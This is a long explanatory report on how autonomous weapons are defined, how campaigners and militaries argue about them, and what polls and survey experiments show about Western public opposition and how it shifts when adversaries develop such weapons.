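# Western public opposition to autonomous weapons and how democracies respond when adversaries build them

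## What are autonomous weapons, and what is the argument about?

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, such as mines and the guns that shoot down missiles aimed at ships. Drones and image-recognition software now allow engineers to build weapons that search an area for vehicles or people, and the United States, Russia, China and several smaller countries are working on such weapons. Most polls in Western countries have found more people against them than for them. Some defence writers see that opposition as a dangerous handicap, campaigners see it as a reason for a treaty, and others doubt that it constrains anyone.

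The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) how such a weapon works. A person activates it. Its sensors then measure heat, movement, shape or radar signals, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. When the readings match, the weapon strikes. The user therefore chooses a kind of target rather than a particular one, and cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. This uncertainty is central to the ICRC's objections (ICRC, 2026). The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes a mine that explodes under enough weight.

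A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon on the ICRC's definition, because its pilot picks the target and fires, even if from thousands of kilometres away. Being able to navigate by itself or hold its aim on a target that a person has already picked does not make a drone an autonomous weapon either. Software that only recommends targets, such as Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel, also falls outside the definition, since a person still has to order the attack. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, however, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) want regulators to treat AI that advises on lethal force together with AI that applies it, because advice can influence a decision to kill even when the software doesn't carry it out.

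### Degrees of human control

Writers usually sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets on its own. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision once the drone has found a possible target.

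A weapon has a human on the loop when a person watches and can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. For example, warships carry close-in weapon systems, rapid-firing guns that destroy incoming missiles in the last seconds of their flight. The gun can select and fire at a missile by itself while a sailor supervises and can cancel or suspend the engagement. This veto is more useful when the sailor has more time to use it.

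Operators launch the Israeli Harpy, in service since about 1990, towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The weapon then detects a radar by its emissions and destroys it without further human action.

These degrees describe how people use a weapon as much as how engineers build it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", though its chief executive described a stricter practice, and the drone could plausibly operate without either. Outsiders may struggle to tell which rule was in force. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", in a passage that Article 36, a British disarmament group, reproduces. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the Kargu-2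 is fully autonomous and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

Long-accepted defensive weapons make the boundary even harder to draw. The ICRC counts ship guns of this type, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at armoured vehicles, as autonomous weapons or as weapons with an autonomous mode. So does the US Department of Defense, whose definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, instead calls automatic missile defences only "precursors" and says that "fully autonomous weapons" did not yet exist. But it also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervisor has too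 little real control to matter.

A government can truthfully say that it has used autonomous weapons for decades or that it has none, depending on which definition it uses. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Critics of the US definition say it may include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider another influential definition too narrow because it covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes almost everything now in use. A state could support a ban based on that definition without giving up any of its weapons.

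Few people propose scrapping the ship guns, and the practical dispute is mostly about what a weapon may target and how far it may travel. In 2012 the Department of Defense issued the first American directive on the subject. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit all others strictly. Many campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", under which a person should understand, be able to direct, and answer for each use of force. The Department of Defense prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase has a settled definition, and American diplomats have defended the looseness of theirs by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

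### Who organises the opposition

Organised opposition began among specialists in 2009, when a group of concerned scientists founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, brought the issue to a wider audience. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that a machine could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that requires reading a person's intentions, and that it would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing. They also argued that leaders who risk no troops might go to war more readily, and that nobody could fairly be held to account for an unlawful killing. They acknowledged the opposing case that robots would spare soldiers' lives and, according to proponents, harm fewer civilians because they feel no fear or anger.

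In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) set out its demand for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, to be agreed before any state had them. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition at first. Article 36, another member, says in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* that it was the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban. Several members had worked on the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and they used the same method of making a weapon disreputable, gathering willing governments and then writing the prohibition into law.

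The wider Red Cross movement, to which the ICRC belongs, first asked states that same year to consider the humanitarian effects of these weapons. It is more cautious than the Campaign, and its current position would leave many autonomous weapons legal under restrictions. Scientists have mostly expressed their views through open letters and pledges. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Google's Jeff Dean signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

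All of them focus much of their effort on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept them from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

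### The Martens Clause

Public opinion matters to most campaigns because politicians want votes. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it also matters because of the Martens Clause, which the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates knew they could not foresee every weapon or practice, so they declared that in cases the treaty did not cover, people would remain protected by principles drawn from established usage, from "the laws of humanity" and from "the requirements of the public conscience". Versions of the clause appear in many later treaties, including the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which replace "requirements" with "dictates".

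No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) argues that the Martens Clause therefore applies to them, and that the public conscience shows wide support for a ban. If that is right, opinion polls are evidence of what the law already requires, as well as a warning to ministers about the next election.

How much legal weight public opinion carries depends on how one reads the Martens Clause. A contributor to an ICRC blog (2017) distinguishes a broad reading from a more moderate one. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law and can make a weapon unlawful even if no treaty mentions it. The legal case for a ban in *Losing Humanity* relies on this reading. Cautious lawyers take the clause as a guide to interpreting existing rules, or as a reminder that customary law still binds states where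 no treaty applies. On those readings, public opposition alone cannot make a weapon unlawful. The ICRC left the clause out of its 2025 legal analysis and argued from the ordinary rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking precautions.

The legal argument also depends on whose conscience counts. Human Rights Watch's first report offered only scattered expressions of shock as evidence. The political scientist Charli Carpenter then surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that a majority opposed autonomous weapons, as she described in the 2013 openDemocracy article *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*. She granted that the drafters of the clause probably meant world opinion, not the opinion of one country. The legal argument therefore needs evidence from many countries, including Russia and China, whereas the strategic worry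 about public opposition concerns only Western voters' opinions.

### The argument from disadvantage

That worry can be set out in steps:

1. Most people in Western countries object to autonomous weapons.
2. Western governments answer to their publics, so the objection limits what those governments build, buy and allow their forces to use.
3. The governments of adversaries, here mainly Russia and China, do not answer to their publics in the same way, and so face no comparable limit.
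4. Armed forces with autonomous weapons have an advantage over armed forces without them.
5. Therefore public opposition in the West gives adversaries a military advantage.

Step 4 is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it. One reason to believe it is that a drone that waits for a person's approval needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly finds and attacks targets by itself where jamming has cut off communication. The argument also requires "autonomous weapons" to mean the same thing in every step. People who object to a machine that hunts human beings may not object to a gun that shoots down missiles. If their governments give up only the first, they lose only the military advantage that weapon would have given them.

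Officials voice parts of this worry, though they don't always mention the public. *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (Freedberg, 2026) reports a January 2026 speech in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, complained of a "peacetime science fair" at home while adversaries were running a "wartime arms race". Campaigners expect similar pressure. At the Campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) warned that if one country deployed fully autonomous weapons, others might feel compelled to abandon their restraint.

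One reply is that the opposition gives way under threat. People who dislike autonomous weapons in peacetime may accept them once an enemy has them or their own soldiers are dying for lack of them, in which case step 1 fails when it matters. Carpenter's survey hints at how this might happen. Among the minority who supported autonomous weapons, the most common reason in the answers she had analysed by then was protecting American troops.

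Others doubt step 2 and hold that the opposition has little effect on policy. Horowitz (2025), formerly the Pentagon official responsible for American policy on these weapons, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often say it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same point about the 2012 directive, which required a demanding senior review for most proposed autonomous weapons but did not ban them. Human Rights Watch had welcomed that directive as the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons.

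Campaigners do not contest most of the steps in this argument, but they dispute its conclusion. They argue that if restraint by one side is dangerous, the remedy is to bind the other side too, and that public opposition is a reason to seek rules for all. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) repeated the demand a week before the Geneva conference. This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that opposition has little effect, since a public that cannot change its own government's procurement is unlikely to move it towards a treaty. But the claim that opposition weakens under threat can support the campaigners' case, because if the public will consent to these weapons in the first serious war, governments should agree on the rules before it. The reply also requires either that Russia and China accept the rules or that the rules do enough good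 without them.

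## How many people in Western countries oppose autonomous weapons, and why?

The worry about disadvantage starts from the claim that most people in Western countries object to autonomous weapons. In polls that gave little context, between just under half and about three-quarters of Western respondents objected, and Germans and Swedes did so much more often than Americans and the British. Many others had no opinion. When researchers asked people in 2026 to rate particular military uses of AI, respondents were more tolerant than the older polls would suggest. People's reasons matter as much as the totals, because better technology might win over those who object to machines making mistakes but probably not those who object to machines killing at all.

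### The polls of 2013 to 2020

Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, conducted by YouGov, is an early benchmark. She reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that 55% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were unsure. Nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed, while only 10% were strongly in favour. Many of the unsure respondents leaned towards caution when she asked them to explain their answers. In response to a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

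Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right, and among the highly educated. People with military ties were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. This suggests that the objection doesn't come mainly from people who know little about war, although a sample of 1,000 Americans can include only a handful of serving soldiers.

Most of the international figures come from the market research company Ipsos, which put the same question to online panels in 2017, 2018 and 2020. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and that such weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. Ipsos then asked how they felt about the use of these weapons in war.

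Across all the countries polled, 56% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons in January 2017 and 61% did in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019). Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61% again in the last round. Stop Killer Robots, which sponsored that round, published the country figures in *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*.

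| | Opposed, 2018 | In favour, 2018 | Opposed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 72% | 14% | 68% |
| France | 59% | 16% | 47% |
| Britain | 54% | 21% | 56% |
| United States | 52% | 24% | 55% |
| All countries polled | 61% | 22% | 61% |

Americans had been more willing to accept the weapons in 2017, when 34% were in favour. According to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, 45% of American men supported their use, compared with 23% of women.

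Small changes in the table are weak evidence that opinion shifted. Ipsos puts the accuracy of a national sample of 1,000 at about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is enough to account for the British and American changes. The 2020 samples in most countries also included people aged 65 to 74, whom the 2018 samples had left out, and older people oppose the weapons more. The 12-point fall in French opposition is too large to dismiss in this way, and 30% of French respondents in 2020 had no opinion. All three rounds predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so they describe opinion before drones were used daily in a European war.

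Campaigners paid for much of this polling. Human Rights Watch commissioned the 2018 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which commissioned the 2020 poll itself. Both used the results to press for a treaty. The Campaign reported that opposition had grown in 13 of the 26 countries that had been polled before and listed the largest rises, but did not mention the fall in France. Human Rights Watch added that 75% of people "with a firm opinion" were opposed, a figure that leaves out the 17% who were unsure.

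There is little sign that the sponsors' involvement inflated the American totals, since Carpenter's academic survey had already found 55% opposed. The wording of the Ipsos question is a bigger problem, because it mentioned no alternative weapon, military benefit or enemy. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, point out that such questions may pick up a general dislike of war. For example, a pacifist who would object equally to a piloted bomber is counted as an opponent of autonomous weapons.

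Majorities are larger for a treaty banning autonomous weapons than against using them. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports a 2019 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in ten European countries, in which 73% wanted their country to work for an international ban and 13% did not. Support was 69% in Germany and 60% in Finland, where 28% did not know. A ban is easier to support because it would apply to other countries too.

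A newer poll provides less evidence than its size suggests. Ipsos interviewed 20,025 adults in 27 countries in September and October 2024 for Lex International. The announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (Ipsos, 2024), describes the method and links to the questionnaire but contains no percentages. The sponsor was again an interested party. Swiss Philanthropy Foundation's *Presenting the Peace Fund* (2026) describes the Lex International Fund, which the foundation hosts, as a "strategic communications initiative for international treaties".

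### What Americans think after hearing both sides

More recent American polls show how much the answer depends on the question. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults about developing "AI-enabled weapons" for use in military conflicts. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports that 48% were against and 39% in favour, but that opinion shifted when Gallup raised the possibility of another country building them. "AI-enabled" is a broader term than "autonomous" and could include software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets to an officer, so the gap between Gallup's 48% and Carpenter's 55% is not evidence that opposition has fallen.

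A few months later, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found a much larger majority for a different proposal. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 74% of 1,202 adults wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

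The Maryland researchers give respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides, which experts from each side have checked, before asking for a decision. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that enemies could gain the upper hand if the United States and its allies held back, and that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties. More respondents, 74% to 81%, found the arguments in favour convincing, including that the risk of losing control of such weapons is too high.

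If 60% found even the weakest argument against the treaty convincing and 74% backed the treaty, at least a third of the sample must have done both. Many Americans therefore seem to accept that restraint could be dangerous and still want a treaty. These views are compatible because a treaty with an enforcement agency is supposed to restrain the enemy too. But the result does not show what these people would want if the enemy refused to sign.

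An ordinary poll records current opinion, including the guesses of people who have never thought about the subject. A consultation in which participants first read a balanced briefing estimates what people would think if they had heard a fair debate. Consultations are therefore a better guide to whether support for a treaty can withstand counter-arguments, but polls are a better guide to how voters will react to a news report about a new drone, since most voters will not have read such a briefing.

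Support was seven points higher, at 81%, when the same programme asked in March 2024. The programme calls the decline small, but its stated margin of error of three points would not easily explain it. It drew respondents from online panels that people choose to join, and two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

The fullest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. A Bavarian research institute, not a campaign group, paid for the survey, and Ipsos conducted it online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

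The six uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine. The non-lethal uses were analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. Two of the lethal uses were identifying possible targets for air strikes and suggesting ways to attack during combat. The third, and the only autonomous weapon among the six, was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

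It received the lowest rating in every country. Ratings for the lethal uses fell as the machine's role grew, with the largest drop when the human was removed. Yet its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper once gives the midpoint as 3.5, but it is 4.) The table shows the ratings in the seven Western countries alongside the average agreement, also out of 7, with a statement that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

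| | Analysing satellite images | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Respondents agreed almost as strongly as the scale allowed that machines must never make life-and-death decisions alone, yet they gave a machine that does so a middling or mildly favourable rating. The wording probably explains some of the gap. Respondents judged a "defence system" destroying "enemy units", a phrase that suggests tanks more than people and does not mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the item describes a defensive weapon,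 whereas most of the debate concerns offensive ones. They expect that views of an offensive weapon would have been more closely linked to principled opposition. An offensive weapon would probably also have received lower ratings.

An average near the midpoint can also reflect wide disagreement rather than indifference. In Britain, Germany and the United States, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was between 1.9 and 2. It would be 2 if answers were spread evenly across all seven points. Many people found the weapon thoroughly inappropriate, and many found it acceptable. Because answers varied so much, the British average has a sampling error of about 0.14 either way, so even Britain cannot be placed below the midpoint with confidence.

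The averages may also make the public look slightly more permissive than it is, because they leave out people who gave no rating. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses. Across the nine countries, people who rated none of the uses tended to be older, female or less educated, and were more likely to hold principled objections to lethal autonomy. Jungherr and colleagues corrected for this in their statistical models by estimating the missing answers, but not in the country averages.

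The survey cannot show whether opposition has weakened since 2020, because Jungherr and colleagues asked whether one example was appropriate, while Ipsos had asked whether people supported the use of a whole class of weapons. Germans had been much more opposed than the British in the Ipsos polls but were slightly more accepting in 2026. Russia's invasion could have changed German minds, and in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more did rate military AI more favourably. But the different wording could equally explain the change, and Jungherr and colleagues advise caution in comparing averages between countries.

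They were more interested in which attitudes went with support, so they measured principled opposition with the statement about life-and-death decisions and two others, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms and that using them is morally unacceptable. They then estimated how much people's ratings differed for each standard deviation of difference in an attitude, holding other attitudes, age, sex and education constant.

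Principled opposition was almost unrelated to the average rating across all six uses (β = -0.02, where β is the difference in points on the seven-point scale). It had a clear but modest link to the rating of the autonomous weapon alone (β = -0.17), in an analysis the researchers had not registered in advance. A general belief that AI benefits society was much more strongly linked to both ratings (β = 0.63 and 0.74, respectively). People who were more willing to use military force also tended to be more supportive of military AI.

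In practice, opposition to autonomous weapons does not extend to military AI as a whole. A government that buys target-finding software but keeps an officer in charge of the attack is unlikely to meet as much resistance as one that removes the officer. The modest figure of -0.17 should be read with caution because nearly everybody agreed with the principled statements, leaving few dissenters to compare with the rest, and the defensive wording probably weakened the link further.

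Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more favourable to its military use. They suggest that some people may think their country must not leave a dangerous technology to others, or that people who believe AI is important may see both large risks and large benefits in it. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

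### Moral conviction and the fear of mistakes

Opponents of autonomous weapons most often choose a moral reason when pollsters offer them a list. In both 2018 and 2020, 66% of the opponents in the Ipsos polls agreed that these weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". In 2020, 53% also said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% worried about technical failures. Only opponents answered this question, and they made up 61% of the sample, so about 40% of all respondents chose the moral reason. Respondents could choose more than one reason, and the list closely followed campaigners' arguments.

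Horowitz (the former Pentagon official) and Maxey (2026) show in *Morally opposed?* why a moral objection need not be fixed. They separate two questions that the Ipsos list mixes: whether a person holds a view as a moral conviction, and whether the view concerns the nature of the weapon or the results of using it. Combining the answers gives four kinds of reasoning.

One person might believe it is wrong for a machine to kill anyone, however accurately. Another might believe with equal conviction that it is wrong to put civilians at risk, and oppose autonomous weapons because they might do so. Both would tick the box about a moral line, but if autonomous weapons spared civilians, the second person's principles would give them a reason to support the weapons. Two other people might hold similar views without much conviction, one disliking the idea of machines that kill and the other doubting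 that they work.

Horowitz and Maxey used two large American election surveys and found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had a mixture of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians. The size of a majority against autonomous weapons is therefore not a reliable sign of how long it will last.

In a 2023 study, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this dependence on outcomes directly. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could strike it with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one drone, and a computer program would choose it for the other without further human input. Respondents read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, then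 said which one the commander should use.

Only 7% of respondents chose the autonomous drone when given no further information. Other respondents, randomly selected, also read about the risk of error in earlier operations. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled when both drones carried the same risk, and rose about tenfold again when the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians. Applied to the initial 7%, these ratios imply that roughly one person in eight chose the autonomous drone in the first case and about six in ten in the second.

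The starting figure of 93% comes from a forced choice between two drones, so it does not mean that 93% of Americans oppose autonomous weapons. Without further information, the scenario gave respondents no reason to prefer the autonomous drone. The experiment does show that the preference was easy to overturn. Many people had evidently assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate survey using the same scenario, 300 Americans estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at an average of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

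Respondents who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to prefer the piloted one. Support for the autonomous drone was not significantly higher when the piloted drone was much more dangerous than when it was only modestly more dangerous. A minority apparently wanted a human to make the decision even if that meant some additional civilian deaths.

Philosophers and campaigners often explain that remaining objection in terms of human dignity, arguing that a machine that cannot understand the value of a life treats its victim as an object. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found limited evidence that this explains public opinion. A month after their first survey, they asked 836 of the respondents about dignity, including a question about a machine that executes prisoners. People who cared more about dignity were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone, but the connection weakened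 when that drone endangered more civilians. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and being killed by an autonomous one, yet 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. Some people evidently feel that machines should not kill, but don't explain that feeling the way philosophers do.

Accountability had even less influence. Most respondents in that survey thought it would be harder to hold somebody responsible for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous. But telling people in the main experiment that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings made no significant difference to their choice. The researchers caution that this statement may have been too weak to reassure anyone.

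These findings seem to contradict the Ipsos polls, in which moral objections came well ahead of technical failure. Among people in the experiment who had received no risk figures, most of those who preferred the pilot mentioned the danger of mistakes when they explained their choice in their own words. Each method probably encouraged a different answer, because Ipsos offered opponents a moral statement to agree with, while the experiment had just reminded respondents that civilians might die by mistake. Many people probably hold both objections and mention whichever one the question brings to mind.

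Participants in the experiment were also told that the autonomous drone made fewer errors. Outside a survey, citizens would have to believe that claim, which would probably come from a government or manufacturer with an interest in making it. A single widely reported accident could make them stop believing it. *Algorithmic Aversion?* does not treat public support for these weapons as inevitable, because the technology may never outperform human operators. It advises campaigners to combine the moral case against the weapons with the warnings about accidents, because a campaign that relied on the warnings alone could lose public support if the weapons improved.

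A later experiment suggests that people outside the United States are also sensitive to errors. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, covered the United States, Germany, Brazil and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries, including Germany, where people had been among the firmest opponents in the Ipsos polls. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

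## Does opposition weaken when an adversary builds them?

Americans become more willing to develop military AI when a pollster mentions that other countries are already doing so. In two polls taken seven years apart, support grew by about one respondent in seven. Opponents led before the mention and supporters led by a wider margin after it, though between a quarter and a third of respondents stayed opposed. Experiments that randomly varied what people read had broadly similar results, although in one of them the information about other countries did not change support for international limits. Researchers have hardly studied the question in Europe, so the answer there is much less certain.

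### Two polls that asked twice

In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington research institute, asked 2,000 American internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" It then repeated the question with the condition "if we know adversaries already are developing them". Gallup ran a similar survey in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation that promotes American competitiveness in AI. Gallup asked about developing AI-enabled weapons for conflicts with other countries, and then about developing them if other nations did so first (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

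| | In favour | Against | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings 2018, no condition | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Brookings 2018, adversaries already developing them | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup 2025, no condition | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup 2025, other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

When respondents were asked to assume that adversaries were building the weapons, support in the 2018 Brookings poll rose by 15 points and opposition fell by 14, which turned a nine-point lead for opponents into a 20-point lead for supporters. In the 2025 Gallup poll, support rose by 14 points and opposition fell by 16, and opponents' nine-point lead became a 21-point lead for supporters. Much of the new support was firm. The share answering "definitely yes" in the Brookings poll rose from 18% to 29%, and Axios reports that strong support in the Gallup poll rose by 13 points to 25%.

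These majorities reversed because a fairly small group changed their answers. If the same people answered both of Gallup's questions and nobody became less supportive, then 39% favoured the weapons whatever other countries did, 14% favoured them only if others went first, 32% opposed them even then, and 15% were unsure. The same assumptions give 30%, 15%, 25% and 30% for Brookings. If some people did become less supportive, perhaps because they feared an arms race, more than 14% or 15% must have moved towards support.

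Brookings lists the two questions as the ninth and tenth items of one questionnaire, so the same people apparently answered the plain question and then, immediately afterwards, the conditional one. This could have distorted the shift in either direction. Respondents could see exactly what had changed, and may have taken the change as a hint that the pollster expected a different answer, which would exaggerate the shift. But people also dislike contradicting what they have just said, which would shrink it. A poll of this design cannot show which tendency was stronger.

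Vigers and Lall do not say whether Gallup asked everybody both questions or asked each half of the sample only one. If Gallup split the sample, question order could not have affected the answers, and chance differences between the halves would explain perhaps four or five of the 14 points. If everybody answered both, the Gallup result has the same weakness as the Brookings one. The 14-point difference might then be a poor guide to how people would react to a news report if they had not just answered the question without the condition.

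The condition was already true. Russia and China were working on military AI in 2018 and still were in 2025, so a respondent who had this in mind from the start had no reason to change their answer. In the same Gallup survey, 87% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, but many of them apparently did not connect that expectation with the question about American weapons until Gallup did. If so, a politician could produce much of the shift just by mentioning China, even if China had built no new weapon.

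Neither poll measures opinion on autonomous weapons alone. "AI technologies for warfare" could include software that schedules fuel deliveries. Vigers and Lall describe Gallup's question as being about "AI-enabled autonomous weapons" at one point and "AI-enabled weapons" elsewhere. They also refer to "other nations", which includes allies as well as enemies, though the Axios headline names China.

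The Brookings and Gallup polls both asked about developing weapons, which a person can support without wanting to use them. In February 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, asked Americans about AI-controlled weapons in a question that did not depend on whether other countries were developing them. It found that 49% supported researching the weapons but not deploying them, while only 21% favoured deployment. Some of the people who changed their answers in the Brookings or Gallup polls may have wanted the weapons developed in case the country needed them, without consenting to their use.

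Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for the same partner in June 2026. The key findings in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) cover AI use, trust in AI, preferences for worker training and AI's expected effects on the economy. None covers weapons, so they can't be used to check the 2025 shift.

### Experiments on foreign development

A survey experiment avoids the problem of order because each respondent sees only one version of the text, chosen at random. Any difference between the groups must then come from the wording or from chance. Horowitz published an early experiment of this kind in the journal *Research & Politics* in 2016. Some respondents gave their view of autonomous weapons with no context. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them.

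Without any context, 48% of survey respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% favoured them and 15% were unsure. Horowitz (2016) explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a reply to his critics, that support was significantly higher when the survey text made the weapons seem more necessary. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka write in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that opposition in the study weakened "substantially" when the weapons had greater military utility than the alternatives.

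Horowitz used a convenience sample, people who were easy to recruit and did not necessarily resemble the population. This is a bigger problem for the percentages than for the effect of the wording, because random assignment makes the groups similar to each other even if the whole sample is unusual. He points out that the answers given without context resembled those in Carpenter's representative 2013 survey. Opponents led in both surveys, but by 29 points in hers and only 10 in his.

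According to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report of a lecture in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz went further in speech, saying that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that American adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. That is too strong, at least for the public as a whole. A quarter of Brookings' respondents and a third of Gallup's still said no under a similar condition, and others may have said yes while still having qualms.

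*AI on the Battlefield?* revisits the question in a later experiment with 2,500 Americans, now that people know AI better and international politics is less certain. Support for lethal autonomous weapons was higher among respondents who learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Outside the experimental part, support was also higher among people who perceived competition from other countries and those with favourable views of AI in general, militarism or American dominance. The study concludes that security concerns can override opposition to weapons people regard as taboo.

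The effect of allies building these weapons complicates that conclusion. A British or French autonomous weapon does not threaten the United States, so fear of attack cannot be the only reason news of it would raise American support. People may infer that a weapon works if friendly governments are paying for it, or that it can't be so shameful if respectable countries want it. They may also dislike seeing their own country fall behind, whoever is ahead. If these motives matter, support could grow as the weapons spread among democracies, even if Russia and China did nothing new.

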